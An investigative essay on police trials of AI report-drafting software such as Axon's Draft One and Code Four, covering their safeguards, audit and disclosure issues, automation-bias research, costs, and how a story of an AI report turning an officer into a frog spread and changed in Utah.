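The Anchorage Police Department in Alaska tried Draft One free for 90 days and decided not to keep using it. Deputy Chief Gina Burington explained the decision to a committee of the city's Assembly in December 2024, as Early (2024) reported in *Anchorage police not moving forward with using AI to write reports*. The department had hoped to save significant time but didn't, because the time officers spent reviewing drafts cut into the time they saved on writing. Officers also had to add whatever they had seen but not said aloud. Burington left open the possibility of trying again when the technology improves.

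She gave no measurements, so Anchorage is weaker evidence than Manchester, but it adds a reason. The Oklahoma City sergeant got his draft in seconds, but his recording ran to nearly an hour. Playing all of it to check the draft would have taken him longer than he normally spends typing a report.

So the software saves time only if officers check most of a draft from memory and replay the recording just for the parts that look doubtful, and a plausible sentence picked up from a television wouldn't look doubtful. Departments that report large savings may have quicker officers, simpler cases or officers who check less, and the number of minutes saved doesn't show which.

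Manchester dropped Draft One in 2024 too, according to the technology blog Techdirt.

### How Draft One's safeguards work

Axon doesn't dispute that drafts can be wrong. The City of Boulder, a customer, tells residents that Draft One narratives can contain mistakes and that officers must review and sign off on them. Several features are supposed to make sure officers do this.

Every draft has gaps marked [INSERT] throughout. In a sample in Axon's *Study Overview*, a driver gets a warning for speeding in a school zone, and the software leaves a gap for the "justification for issuing a warning instead of a citation". An officer has to fill in or delete each gap before copying or submitting the text, according to Axon's launch materials in Police Magazine. Deleting a gap takes much less thought than filling it in.

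Seeded errors test whether the officer is reading at all. Stanley gives the example of a flying squirrel entering the scene. The feature is optional, and Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, said that feedback was "not-great" and that most agencies were saying they wouldn't use it. *AI Witness* (Kelley, 2025) found that among neighboring Colorado departments, Arvada and Westminster had disabled seeded errors, while Frederick and Wheat Ridge used them. Summit County, Utah, also uses them.

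Axon's materials don't discuss one side effect of seeded errors. If a draft says that an officer turned into a frog, the officer reviewing it might assume the sentence is a routine test and delete it, without suspecting that the transcript had picked up audio from a television.

Spitzer-Williams, the Draft One product manager, told KQED that the statement officers sign at the end is "arguably the most important" step. It makes one person answerable for the report, which matters in court, but an officer can sign it after only skimming the draft. According to records that EFF obtained, Axon also had to tell police in Frederick about a bug that had let officers bypass the safeguards against submitting unread drafts at least three times.

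A department can also choose to print a disclosure at the end of each report, so that prosecutors and defense lawyers know the software wrote the first draft. This is separate from the statement the officer signs on the screen. The Frederick department turned the disclosure off. A sergeant there then wrote to Axon that the department could no longer identify its AI-drafted reports, according to EFF.

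The journalist Tekendra Parmar found the same practice beyond Frederick in his Mother Jones investigation, *Government Documents Show Police Disabling AI Oversight Tools*. Marketplace's *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025) summarizes his findings: agencies had turned off the tools that show which reports AI had written, and many departments trying Draft One weren't disclosing that they used it. That can leave both sides in a criminal case unaware that they should ask about the draft.

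Draft One's default settings restrict it to minor incidents and charges, but Axon tells customers that each agency controls this. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida allowed it only for incidents without a criminal charge. But Stanley quotes Axon executives saying that prosecutors and police agencies were "rapidly turning off the restrictions" and that most agencies then using the product used it for everything. This was in 2024, before anyone had independently studied whether the drafts were accurate.

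Draft One's audit log could help someone find errors later, but it couldn't prevent them. It recorded three kinds of action: requesting a draft, signing the statement and changing the settings. It didn't record what the software wrote or what the officer changed, so the entries would be the same whether an officer rewrote half a draft or changed nothing.

### The ACLU's objections

In his 2024 white paper for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Stanley accepts that drafts might become more accurate but still opposes them. His most interesting argument is that an officer who reads an account of an event before writing down what he remembers may end up remembering the account rather than the event.

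Psychologists have known for decades that what people read after an event can change their memory of it. In a 1978 experiment, Elizabeth Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns showed students slides of a car accident, including one of a car stopped at a road sign. A later question named either the sign they had seen or a different one. When the students then had to pick out the slide they had seen, 75% of those who had read the correct name chose correctly, compared with 41% of those who had read the wrong one. The questions differed by a single word, while an AI draft contains several hundred words about the event the officer has to remember.

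The Oklahoma City sergeant's report shows how the problem could arise. He was delighted with it, but Fortune reported that it included another officer's mention of the color of the suspects' car, which he didn't remember hearing. The detail was on the recording and was probably right. But in Draft One's standard statement, an officer vouches that the report reflects his own recollection, and the sergeant got this detail from the draft. If the color had come from a television, he would have had no memory to check it against.

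Stanley's larger concern is the loss of an independent source of evidence. An officer's memory and a recording can confirm or contradict each other, but a report that summarizes the recording gives a court no separate account. The ACLU therefore wants officers to give their account before they watch any footage, especially after a police shooting. This problem predates the software, since many officers already watch their footage before writing, but the software makes a draft based on the recording the starting point for routine reports too.

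Police who use the software see the recording as the solution. Ian White, a captain in Campbell, told KQED that the body camera video is the "gold standard" and that anyone can use it to resolve a mistake in a report. He expects AI to make reports more accurate. He may be right about details such as times and exact words, which people remember badly. But somebody has to suspect a mistake and check the video to correct it, and the video can't show what the officer saw outside the frame or believed at the time.

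Because Draft One relies on speech to draft reports, officers have also started describing the scene aloud. Venegas says things like "The mirror is broken" so that the software will pick them up. Spitzer-Williams sees this as a benefit, since officers explain more to the people they are dealing with. The ACLU has documented a misleading form of narration, in which officers shout "stop resisting" at someone who is complying. Spitzer-Williams called this a "real concern" but didn't think Draft One would make it worse. However, a false description spoken at the scene goes into the transcript, and from there it can reach the report.

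The white paper also raises the issue of bias. Speech recognition makes more mistakes with Black English than with standard English, and a language model may turn a mistaken transcript into a confident statement. Axon said in *Reporting Live*, an interview for the police trade site Officer, that its tests had found no statistically significant differences across races. That result is reassuring about the language model if the transcripts were correct, but the tests wouldn't reveal a transcription problem unless they began with recordings of people who speak differently.

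Ferguson, the law professor, raises another objection. Writing down why he stopped or searched someone makes an officer think about whether the reason was lawful, and it lets his supervisor see if he doesn't know the rules. Both benefits are lost if software writes the reason for him. A gap like the one in Axon's speeding example partly preserves them, as long as the officer answers the question and doesn't delete it.

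Stanley suggests a simpler use of AI, in which the officer would record a spoken account after the incident and software would transcribe and tidy it. This would keep the officer's memory as the source and leave a recording to check the text against. It would also make errors like the frog less likely, because an officer dictating in a parked car is unlikely to have a Disney film playing in the background.

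### Drafts that disappear

In July 2025, EFF published an investigation based on user manuals and records from dozens of police agencies. It mainly found that Draft One didn't keep its drafts. An officer edited the text and copied it into the department's records system, and the original disappeared when he closed the window. If he generated several drafts from the same recording, nobody could later compare them.

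EFF asks whether a person who says "yeah" throughout a conversation, just to show that he is listening, might appear in an AI draft as agreeing or confessing. Suppose a signed report says that a suspect agreed to a search, and the recording has him saying "yeah". A defense lawyer could check the original draft to see whether the software or the officer had interpreted this as consent. Without the draft, she has only the officer's memory of what he typed. Matthew Guariglia, an analyst at EFF, told KQED that an officer caught in a lie could always blame the AI.

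An Axon product manager said at a roundtable that the company discarded the drafts on purpose, to avoid giving police and prosecutors extra "disclosure headaches". Prosecutors must disclose certain evidence to the defense. Under *Brady v. Maryland*, a 1963 Supreme Court decision, this includes information suggesting that the defendant may not be guilty. A draft that contradicts the signed report could fall under that rule, though courts would have to decide whether a particular draft does.

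Another Axon executive compared the AI drafts to the earlier versions of a report that an officer types in a word processor, which nobody has to save. EFF replied that those versions all come from one author, while an AI-drafted report has two, the company's software and the officer. EFF's argument is stronger, because a machine's complete draft is a separate account of the event that the officer may have accepted without change, whereas his own unfinished sentences show what he was thinking of writing. According to Fortune, Smith himself has said that prosecutors never want an officer to testify that the AI wrote something and he didn't. Keeping the draft would be the simplest way to test that excuse.

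EFF's stronger accusation, that Axon designed the product to avoid audits, is harder to judge. Axon has said it wanted to spare its customers from having to disclose drafts, but it could also have left out search tools because they were a low priority. When police in Frederick asked for a list of their AI-drafted reports in August 2024, an Axon representative told them to go through each officer's log and wrote that "this wasn't a scenario we anticipated needing to make easy". Axon then exported the list itself, which it could do because it tracked the reports internally, and later gave Frederick code to do the same.

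The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office printed a disclosure on its AI-drafted reports, so it could find them by searching for the words "Draft One". It found more than 3,000 from December 2024 to March 2025. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, one of the departments that Axon promoted most, didn't require the disclosure and told EFF that their AI-drafted reports were "not searchable".

These findings describe the product in mid-2025. Axon has since added usage reports and an "Original AI-generated draft retention report", both listed in its 2026 user guide. Some states now require police to keep the first draft.

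### Is officer review enough?

The companies and departments rely on the officer to catch the software's errors. Research on other kinds of automation gives reason to doubt that even an experienced, conscientious officer will do so reliably.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and others had only their instruments. When the aid failed to flag a problem, the students who had it were more likely to miss the problem than those without it. They also followed wrong advice from the aid when instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it. Like an officer with a recording, these students had the information they needed, but having the aid made them less likely to use it.

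Training doesn't seem to stop people from relying too much on automation. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, found the same errors in experts and beginners, and practice and instructions didn't prevent them. People were most complacent when other tasks competed for their attention, as they do for a patrol officer with calls waiting.

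Better software could make each remaining error harder to find. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task modeled on baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) then found that people missed far fewer rare targets if they could correct a hasty answer, so part of the effect came from responding too fast. Police officers can take as long as they like to correct a draft, but the software is sold as a way to save them time.

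Seeded errors are a sensible response to this research. Airports similarly insert images of imaginary weapons into X-ray scans so that screeners see threats more often than real ones occur. But those images look like real weapons, whereas a flying squirrel doesn't look like a wrong name or an invented threat. Officers who search for squirrels will get better at finding them, and they can do it without remembering the call. To test memory, a seeded error would have to be plausible, such as a changed street name. If an officer missed it, a false statement could end up in a real report unless the software blocked submission.

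Unlike the people in these experiments, an officer was at the event he is reporting, so he may remember at once that the resident never mentioned a threat. This advantage is greatest right after the call, before he has read the draft. Later readers of the report don't have it. Axon points out that supervisors and report clerks also review reports, but they can check a plausible sentence only against the recording, which takes them as long to play as it would take the officer.

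The Carnegie Mellon exercise, in which officers missed many errors, is closer to police work than a flight simulator is, but those officers hadn't attended the events in the reports. A direct test would compare real drafts with the signed reports and the recordings, and count the errors that officers left in. That test was impossible for ordinary reports because the software deleted every draft. EFF noted in July 2025 that there was little evidence beyond anecdotes about how well the software worked.

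## The Heber City trial and the first accounts of the frog

According to the Park Record, Heber City police chief Parker Sever told the city council in late October 2025 about an AI-drafted report in which an officer had turned into a frog. None of his own officers had tried the software yet. He had heard about the report from his son-in-law, who worked for the police in West Jordan, a suburb of Salt Lake City. About two months later, FOX 13 reported that software had written the same thing about a Heber City officer, though the film playing was different from the one in Sever's account. Techdirt's *Report Says AI That Hallucinated A Cop Into A Frog Is Making* (2026) dates the FOX 13 story to December 19.

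### What Sever told the council

Sever said he was reading the West Jordan report and thinking, "Man, this really looks like an officer wrote it," when he came to a sentence in which the officer turned into a frog and a magic book appeared and began to grant wishes. The people at the scene had "like, 'Harry Potter' on in the background," he said, and the software had added the sound from the television to the report.

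It isn't clear whether Sever saw the text or only heard about it. The Park Record attributes the story to his son-in-law but also quotes Sever saying that he read the report. Both could be true if the son-in-law had a copy. Draft One deleted its drafts at the time, so if West Jordan was using it, either someone copied or photographed the sentence before closing the window, or the sentence got through the officer's review and into a finished report, which would be a much more serious failure.

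West Jordan was probably using Draft One. *AI revolution*, from KSL, another Salt Lake City broadcaster, covered a 90-day trial of the software there. Sergeant Andrew Hercules played a civilian reporting a crime, and Officer Ramon Ramirez had a draft on his laptop within minutes. Ramirez estimated that the software saved him 20 to 30 minutes per report. In February 2025, a spokesperson told The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) that West Jordan was still using AI for reports. Popular Science's *Utah bill would require cops to disclose AI-authored police reports* listed the department among those in Utah that had tested or bought Draft One.

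The Park Record wrote that West Jordan had "recently implemented" its software, which is odd if it meant the product the department had been using since at least February. The department may have signed a full contract after the trial, or it may have changed products. Code Four's co-founder George Cheng had demonstrated his product at six Utah departments by then, but West Jordan isn't among the six the Park Record names.

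Heber City's published papers for the council's October 21 meeting, which open with *Potential Development and Rezone Located at 830 to 844 East Center Street* (2025), list a "Public Safety Report" from Sever. That was probably the occasion for the story, but the summary and discussion under the heading are blank. The city's online notices, such as *City Council Meeting* (2025), link to recordings of meetings, so a recording from October could show which department and film Sever named.

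### How Heber City tested the software

Heber City began its own trial in early November, after Sever had spoken to the council. Sergeant Josh Weishar described Draft One to the Park Record on November 10, about a week into the trial. Selected weekday officers tested Draft One, and weekend officers tested Code Four. Each company provided its product free for two months, and both trials were due to end in January. Officers still wrote their end-of-shift summaries themselves.

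This arrangement let more officers try the software, but it was a poor way to compare the two products. Weekend calls differ from weekday calls, and different officers used each product, so any difference in speed or quality might have come from the calls or the officers. Neither outlet mentions anyone timing the reports or checking them against the recordings.

Weishar, who had used only Draft One, compared it to a brand new car and said most of his colleagues were "kind of awestruck". He thought its drafts were usually more detailed than what he would have written, because an officer typing from memory records the key facts and leaves out the rest. Sever also liked this, saying that an officer who is ten reports behind may cut corners, while the software can give every report the same level of detail.

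The extra detail also makes a draft harder to check, because an officer can't confirm details he doesn't remember. A short report written from memory leaves things out, but the officer at least believes he saw or heard everything in it.

Sergeant Rick Keel told FOX 13 that reports usually take one to two hours and that Code Four was saving him six to eight hours a week. Sever mentioned a sergeant, possibly also Keel, who had finished an hour-long report in eight minutes. At 52 minutes saved per report, Keel would have to write seven to nine reports a week to save that much time, which is plausible for a patrol sergeant. But officers in the Manchester trial averaged 51 minutes on a whole report, including data entry that the software doesn't do. Either Heber City's reports are unusually long or the sergeants were remembering their best cases. Sever was still giving similar figures in May 2026,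 when he told KPCW that a report that used to take an hour now took about ten minutes (*Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing*, 2026).

Heber City tested Draft One without seeded errors, the one feature designed to catch an officer who signs a report without reading it. Chief Sever had told the council about the frog, but he told the Park Record that he hadn't known about the setting and would have to look into its value.

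### What FOX 13 reported in December

FOX 13's story opens by reporting that "earlier this month" software had produced a police report in which a Heber City officer turned into a frog. Keel said the body camera and the report-writing software had "picked up on the movie that was playing in the background", which was *The Princess and the Frog*. He added, "That's when we learned the importance of correcting these AI-generated reports."

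Keel's quote identifies the film, but the department and the month come from the reporter's own sentences. FOX 13 doesn't say which product wrote the sentence about the frog. Its next paragraph introduces Code Four, and a later one mentions that the department was also testing Draft One, so a reader could easily assume it was Code Four.

A FOX 13 reporter then rode along while Keel made a traffic stop, which the department had staged to see whether the software would produce "another unusual report". Back at the station, the software produced a report with timestamps. FOX 13 described the report as fairly normal but said it still needed corrections, without specifying them.

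The demonstration was a weak test of the problem it was meant to investigate, because it staged a roadside stop with no television in the background. To find out whether the software would still mistake a film for real events, the department would have had to stage a call in a living room where *The Princess and the Frog* was playing. Perhaps the more useful result is that the draft still needed corrections, even though the exchange was short and the police had scripted it.

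FOX 13's dates are also uncertain. It reported that the department began testing Code Four "earlier this month", meaning December. But Cheng had come to Heber City before Thanksgiving to demonstrate the product, and Keel told the station that the trial would end in January, as the Park Record also reported. A two-month trial that began in December would have run into February. The trial may have been shorter than two months, or it may have started in November and the reporter's wording was imprecise. FOX 13 used the same phrase to date the frog incident, and no other evidence places it in December.

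### How the two accounts differ

| | Park Record | FOX 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Department | West Jordan | Heber City |
| Date | Before late October 2025 | Early or mid-December 2025 |
| Film | "like, 'Harry Potter'" | *The Princess and the Frog* |
| Content of the report | The officer turned into a frog and a magic book granted wishes | The officer turned into a frog |
| Product | Not named, probably Draft One | Not named, either Draft One or Code Four |
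| Source | Sever, who heard of it from his son-in-law and said he had read the report | Keel, who doesn't say whether he saw the report |

The order of publication doesn't help much, because the Park Record article may have come out before or after FOX 13's story. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, dates its copy of the article only to 2025. The article describes the department's thinking "as of December", so it came out that month. But Sever told the council his story in October, before the trial began. Unless the Park Record got that date wrong, the story can't have come from Heber City's own trial.

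### Two frogs or one?

The simplest way to reconcile the accounts is to suppose that both are true, and that software produced a report of a West Jordan officer turning into a frog by October and another about a Heber City officer in December. Neither account would then have to be mistaken. KSL surveyed Utah's 25 largest police agencies and found four, including West Jordan, piloting Draft One and five more considering AI for reports. A family's television could have affected a report in both cities.

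But it would be quite a coincidence for two departments, linked by the chief's own family, to get the same transformation within a few months, and even harder to believe if each account is right about its film. *Harry Potter* has magic books, but its plots don't center on turning people into frogs or granting wishes. *The Princess and the Frog* has everything in Sever's version. Early in the film, a mother reads "The Frog Prince" aloud from a storybook, characters wish on a star, and the two leads turn into frogs. So Sever's report sounds more like the Disney film than the one he named, and his "like" suggests he wasn't sure of the title.

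If the same film was playing on both occasions, two similar errors would be less surprising, because the software would have picked up a lot of dialogue about becoming a frog each time. The shared film would also make it easier to believe that there was only one report.

On that view, the event happened in West Jordan. Sever's son-in-law told him about it, Sever told the council and presumably his own officers, and by December the department was telling it as a lesson from its own trial. People often retell stories this way without meaning to deceive. This would explain the similar wording, the storybook and the wishes. It would also explain why the Park Record mentions a frog in West Jordan but none in Heber City. Its reporter had talked to Sever and Weishar about the trial and was still updating the article in December.

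FOX 13's account counts against this explanation. The station stated as fact that the officer was from Heber City, gave a month, and described a test to see whether the software would repeat the error. Keel's "we learned" also suggests he was describing his own department's experience, though a police officer might say "we" about the profession. If the Heber City report that mentioned a frog was written in December, it could have appeared after the Park Record's last interview.

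A reporter's mistake would leave much the same evidence. Keel might have correctly told FOX 13 that this had happened to another department, and the station might have attributed the incident to his. FOX 13 still connected the report with Heber City when it rewrote its headline on January 1 to feature the frog, so it either stood by the claim or hadn't rechecked it. The Park Record is less likely to have confused the departments, because it explains how Sever knew and identifies the relative who told him. If it was wrong about West Jordan, it would also have to be wrong about the October date, since Heber City's officers didn't have the software then.

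A single West Jordan report that people later retold as Heber City's would explain more of the details than the alternatives, but the difference is too small to rule out a second report with a frog in it. Heber City's draft council minutes for December 2 (Heber City, 2025) don't settle the question. Sever was present, and the minutes don't mention AI reports, a frog or a purchase. But an error dated only to "earlier this month" might not have happened yet, and the agenda was mostly about airport leases, housing and sewers.

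Both accounts trace the sentence to a television, and this is the better explanation because in each one a police officer connects the sentence to a particular film. A seeded error could look much the same, though, and a magic book that grants wishes would fit the style of the ACLU's flying squirrel. An officer who found such a sentence and remembered a fantasy film in the room might have blamed the film. Provo's police used seeded errors in their Draft One trial, but there is no evidence on whether West Jordan did. In Heber City, a seeded error could have come only from Code Four, because the department had left the setting off in Draft One, and Code Four's seeded errors are usually single odd words.

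Where the error happened, and whether it happened more than once, affects how much we can learn about the software from it. If it happened only in West Jordan, the product was probably Draft One, which doesn't use video. A single error might have been a freak result, but a second would mean that the mistake can recur.

### What the software would have cost

Sever estimated that Draft One would cost Heber City about $30,000 a year and Code Four between $6,000 and $8,000. Code Four cost $30 per officer per month, so his estimate implies licenses for 17 to 22 officers. For the same number of officers, Draft One would cost between $114 and $147 per officer per month, four or five times as much.

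The two estimates may not cover the same number of people. At East Palo Alto's price for Draft One, $30,000 would cover 36 cameras. Heber City's price may have been higher, or the Draft One estimate may have included more officers.

Cheng said Axon's product could cost up to $400 per officer per month with add-ons such as extra video storage and processing. For 17 to 22 officers, that would be about $82,000 to $106,000 a year, around three times what Sever expected to pay. Sever's estimate is the better guide to what Heber City would have spent, because Cheng was trying to win the contract and $400 was the maximum.

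Either product could easily pay for itself if it saved as much time as officers said it did. Heber City police officers earn an average of $41.49 an hour, according to an on-call pay proposal in the council's October papers. At that wage, Code Four would pay for itself if it saved each officer about ten minutes a week, or less than nine hours a year. Draft One would have to save the whole department 723 hours a year, which two or three officers could cover if they each saved as much time as Keel claimed. The wage excludes benefits, so the real thresholds are lower.

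This saving would not appear in the city's accounts, because the officers would be paid the same and spend the time on patrol, as Sever wanted. He argued that people change their behavior when they see an officer on the road, and that an officer in the station does nothing to slow drivers down. Whether the money was well spent therefore depended on how much time the software saved, and Heber City had only its officers' impressions of that.

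Sever could approve spending on his own only up to a certain amount, and Draft One would have cost enough to need the council's permission. Code Four was below the limit, so the department could buy it without a public vote or any debate over safeguards. In December the department was leaning toward Code Four because it cost less and, in the department's view, wrote more comprehensive reports.

### Why the Summit County sheriff said no

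The sheriff's office in neighboring Summit County had just reached the opposite conclusion. It gave Draft One to six patrol deputies for 90 days and barred them from using it for major incidents or anything that might lead to a felony charge. On November 25, Sergeant Skyler Talbot told the Park Record that the office wouldn't keep using it after the free trial.

Summit County had turned on the seeded errors that Heber City left off. Talbot said they made deputies read and check each draft but made the time savings less impressive. The office considered the setting essential, so it judged the product by the time saved with the setting on and concluded that buying it wouldn't be "fiscally responsible" for a department of its size and call volume. Talbot still called the technology useful and said the decision could change within months or years.

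Heber City's officers may have been happier with Draft One partly because nobody made them read so carefully, and seeded errors may have used up the time it saved Summit County's deputies. But six deputies in one office and a handful of officers in another aren't a controlled comparison, and neither agency published any timings. Summit County's deputies also used the software only for lesser incidents, which have shorter reports and so less typing to save.

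Provo's trial suggests that officers can still find the software useful under strict checks. The department told The Salt Lake Tribune that officers had to remove the planted errors and write at least 10% of each report themselves, and that participants still said the program saved them a lot of time. These were again officers' own impressions, so they don't show that Summit County was wrong. But Provo's officers were describing the software with its safeguards on, while Heber City's were describing a faster setup that a cautious department might not be willing to use.

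### The defense lawyers' objections and Sever's reply

David Ferguson, the executive director of the Utah Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, told the Park Record that he had several concerns, including the extra footage defense lawyers would have to watch and the loss of clues to an officer's biases. (He is not the law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson.) Lawyers read police reports partly to see what the officer chose to emphasize and how he described people. If software chooses the words, those clues may disappear without the officer being any less biased.

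He also objected to building a case around the recording. He said that if the report is whatever the camera picked up, that becomes the "proposed truth", and like the ACLU, he worried that it could alter an officer's memory. He asked why officers would then need to testify at all, and called it "deeply offensive" to prosecute people based on cameras and whatever software considers relevant. The frog is an example of his concern about relevance, because the software treated a film as part of the incident.

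Some police officers feel the same way. Sergeant Raymond Ormond of the Utah County Sheriff's Office told The Salt Lake Tribune that after 20 years in law enforcement, he wanted to type every letter of any report he might testify about. Tyler Clancy, a Provo officer and state legislator, declined to use Draft One during his department's trial because he prefers humans to be in charge, though he noticed no drop in the quality of his colleagues' reports.

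Other objections concern errors that would affect some people more than others. David Ferguson said that transcription could go wrong with accents and slang, and that software working from video might misread the faces and body language of people from minority groups. The second risk is relevant to Code Four, which uses video and, according to FOX 13, can also track people's tone and sentiment. A report that describes a frightened person as hostile could influence a judge, and it would be much harder to disprove than one that says an officer turned into a frog. In April 2024 Axon promised a more detailed report on its tests of Draft One for racial bias, but the Park Record couldn't find one. David Ferguson also pointed out that public-records laws don't apply to private companies as they do to police departments, so defense lawyers may be unable to examine the software.

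His most practical objection was that officers would stop reading the drafts. He didn't mind an officer cutting an hour's work to ten minutes, but he objected to one who decides he can do it in 30 seconds. He thought it naive to think this wouldn't become normal for some officers and acceptable in some departments.

Sever answered that other people would catch a bad report. After an officer signs it, a supervisor must check that it is complete and accurate and sign it too. It then goes to the records department, which often sends reports back. At least one of these three readers would probably notice a frog. But a reader who wasn't at the scene has little way to spot a plausible error. Sever himself thought an officer had written the West Jordan report until he reached the frog. If an earlier line had also come from the television but sounded like ordinary police work, he would have had no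 reason to notice it.

Sever also said that an officer who repeatedly failed to review his drafts would face discipline and could lose his job. But the department had no easy way to detect such failures, because there were no seeded errors in Draft One and no original drafts to compare with the signed reports.

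## How the story spread and changed, January to May 2026

The frog first appeared as the opening anecdote in a feature about public safety, which FOX 13 published on December 19, 2025, under a headline about police using AI "to keep streets safer". On January 1 the station put up a new headline that began "Ribbit ribbit!" and said AI programs in Heber City had claimed an officer turned into a frog. A short video of a tree frog accompanied the new headline, but the opening paragraphs stayed the same. Tim Cushing of Techdirt identified the headline change from the story's web address, which still contained the old headline, and from copies in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages.

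Cushing guesses that the station chose its first headline to stay on good terms with the police, but he has no evidence. He more fairly complains that nothing in the story shows that AI made any street safer. Sergeant Keel talked about the hours he saved, but the reporter didn't ask what officers did with them.

The story then spread quickly. Neatorama published *AI-Generated Police Report Says That Officer Turned into a Frog* (2026) on January 5, Newser published *AI Police Report Claims Cop Turned Into Frog* (2026) on January 6, and Axios ran its story on January 7. In India, NDTV published *AI-Generated Police Report Claims Officer Transformed Into Frog, Department Issues Clarification*. The "clarification" seems to be just what Keel had told FOX 13.

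One widely copied version may be older than FOX 13's new headline. Tangermann wrote in *Cops Forced to Explain Why AI Generated Police Report Claimed Officer Transformed*, a story for the technology site Futurism, that Draft One launched "last year" and Code Four "this year". Those launches were in 2024 and 2025, so he probably wrote the story in the last days of 2025. The attention it brought may be why FOX 13 changed its headline.

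### Which product got the blame

Retellings most often add a claim about which product was at fault. FOX 13's December text doesn't identify the product that wrote the sentence, but Tangermann blames Draft One, as do VICE's *An AI-Generated Police Report Claimed a Cop Transformed Into a Frog*, Blaze News' *Utah police report claims officer shape-shifted into a frog* and the technology site TechSpot. Blaze News asked Axon for a comment but didn't print one.

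FOX 13 may have named Draft One when it revised the story in January. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026), a blog post from October, says the station identified the product, while Particle.news' *AI Police Report in Utah Erroneously Says Officer Turned Into a Frog* says the police did. Neither quotes anyone naming it. Cushing, who looked at both versions of the story, also blames Draft One, but the passages he quotes don't mention it.

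Tangermann's story led with Draft One and mentioned Code Four near the end, the reverse of FOX 13's December text. Either he swapped the two or the station did in a revision. In both cases, the writers who followed would have shared a single source, so their agreement is weak evidence.

They could still be right, since Draft One doesn't use video, which could show a television, and KSL saw West Jordan's police testing that product. But Above the Law's *Police Wonder If AI Bodycam Reports Are Accurate After Model Transforms Officer* goes too far in saying that the rival product, Code Four, which uses the footage itself, "was not fooled". There is no sign that anyone ran the same recording through Code Four.

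### The chief, the sergeant and the staged stop

Rude Vulture's *AI Used for Police Reports Hallucinates Officer's "Transformation" Into a Frog* attributes the error to "Code 4" and names Parker Sever, the police chief, as the officer who became a frog. The confusion probably came from the Park Record article, which opens with Sever telling the council about the frog and mentions West Jordan only in the next sentences. Rude Vulture left West Jordan out, took the film from FOX 13 and kept the October date, which falls before Heber City's own trial.

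Rude Vulture also calls Sergeant Rick Keel "Riggs" and says he saves about four hours a week, rather than six to eight. "Riggs" and "Code 4" look like speech recognition errors, so the writer may have relied on an automatic transcript of the broadcast.

Law Officer's *Did A Police Officer Turn Into A Frog?* (2026) also omits the Park Record's conflicting account. It describes how officers can set a draft's level of detail, in words very close to the Park Record's, but doesn't mention West Jordan or *Harry Potter*. It puts "shape-shifted into a frog" in quotation marks, as if quoting the police report, but the phrase is FOX 13's. The wording Sever recited to the council is the closest to the report's own.

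Other writers linked the frog to a traffic stop. The motoring site MotorBiscuit places it in the draft report from the stop that police staged for FOX 13, with Keel as the frog and a driver accused of watching Netflix at the wheel. Particle.news also places it in the staged stop. VICE and Carscoops, another motoring site, place it in a traffic stop, but not the staged one. FOX 13's order of events rules out the staged stop, because the department arranged that stop after the frog report and got a "fairly normal" report from it.

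The staged report's errors also came to sound more numerous and serious as the story spread. FOX 13 didn't say how many corrections the report needed or how serious they were. Tangermann wrote that the demonstration "turned into a disaster" and that the report needed plenty of corrections. Particle.news wrote that reviewers "flagged numerous inaccuracies".

### Did anyone catch it in time?

TechSpot says the officer noticed the sentence before submitting the report, but Carscoops says the software worked the film into "the official record". Neither FOX 13 nor the Park Record makes clear whether the officer caught the sentence during review, and Keel's remark about the importance of correcting reports is consistent with both versions.

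One retelling made a safeguard look like a malfunction. Cushing had quoted a passage that uses "silly sentences" to describe errors that Draft One inserts deliberately as a test. Nott's *How AI Integration Used by Law Enforcement Fails the Public*, published in *Criminal Legal News*, lists Techdirt as a source and warns that AI could insert "silly sentences" that hurried officers might miss.

### The frog in the incident databases

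Two public databases of AI failures recorded different versions of the story. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated monitor that collects AI events from the news. Its January 2 entry, *AI Police Report Error Claims Officer Turned Into Frog in Utah*, places the event in Heber City and names Draft One. The OECD labels both the entry's summary and its explanation of why the event belongs in the database "[AI generated]". It also warns that the entries don't represent its official views.

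According to the explanation, the source article covers bias and accountability. Tangermann's story covers them but FOX 13's December text doesn't, so the monitor may have got "Draft One" from him or from someone who copied him.

The monitor separates incidents, where AI has done harm, from hazards, where it plausibly could. The software classed the frog case as an incident and listed harm to reputation, the public interest and human rights. But its explanation covers only how such errors can affect police records and might affect people's rights, and doesn't identify anyone who was harmed. In September 2026 the monitor classed worries about an AI agent from Meta as a hazard because nobody had reported actual harm. By that standard, the frog case is also a hazard, unless a false sentence in a police report counts as harm in itself.

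The AI Incident Database stores copies of news articles as numbered reports and groups them into numbered incidents. Its Report 6772 is a verbatim copy of the Park Record article, so the database's version includes West Jordan and *Harry Potter*. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 108 incidents added to the database from November 2025 to January 2026, and the frog story is not among them. The closest is Incident 1299, in which body-camera footage reportedly contradicted an immigration agent's account of using force, which was apparently written with ChatGPT. The frog story may have received its own incident number later, or editors may have filed the article under an older incident.

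The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had about 17,600 such entries in mid-September 2026. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents from May to July, according to Atherton, which is 37% more than in the three months that included the frog incident.

These numbers depend on what journalists write about and when someone adds it to the databases. One of the 108 incidents dates from 2020. The OECD's total includes warnings and speeches, and two of its entries for September 12 seem to cover the same appeals by AI company leaders to slow development. Researchers can use an entry to find the original story and as evidence that a kind of error has probably happened. They can't use it to work out how often AI-drafted police reports are wrong, because the databases don't record how many drafts there were and journalists can't report errors that nobody notices. Anyone who combined the two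 databases' entries on the frog report would find two departments and two films, and would have to guess whether they describe one event or two.

### A joke or a warning

Some writers treated the frog as a joke with a simple lesson. Putman wrote for the police trade site Police1 that the department had to make "a slight edit", under a headline that attributed the "comical error" to the Disney film. OutKick's *AI Backfires In Utah After Police Report Claims Officer Turned Into a Frog* called the error easy to spot. Law Officer concluded that AI can draft a report but humans are responsible for the final version.

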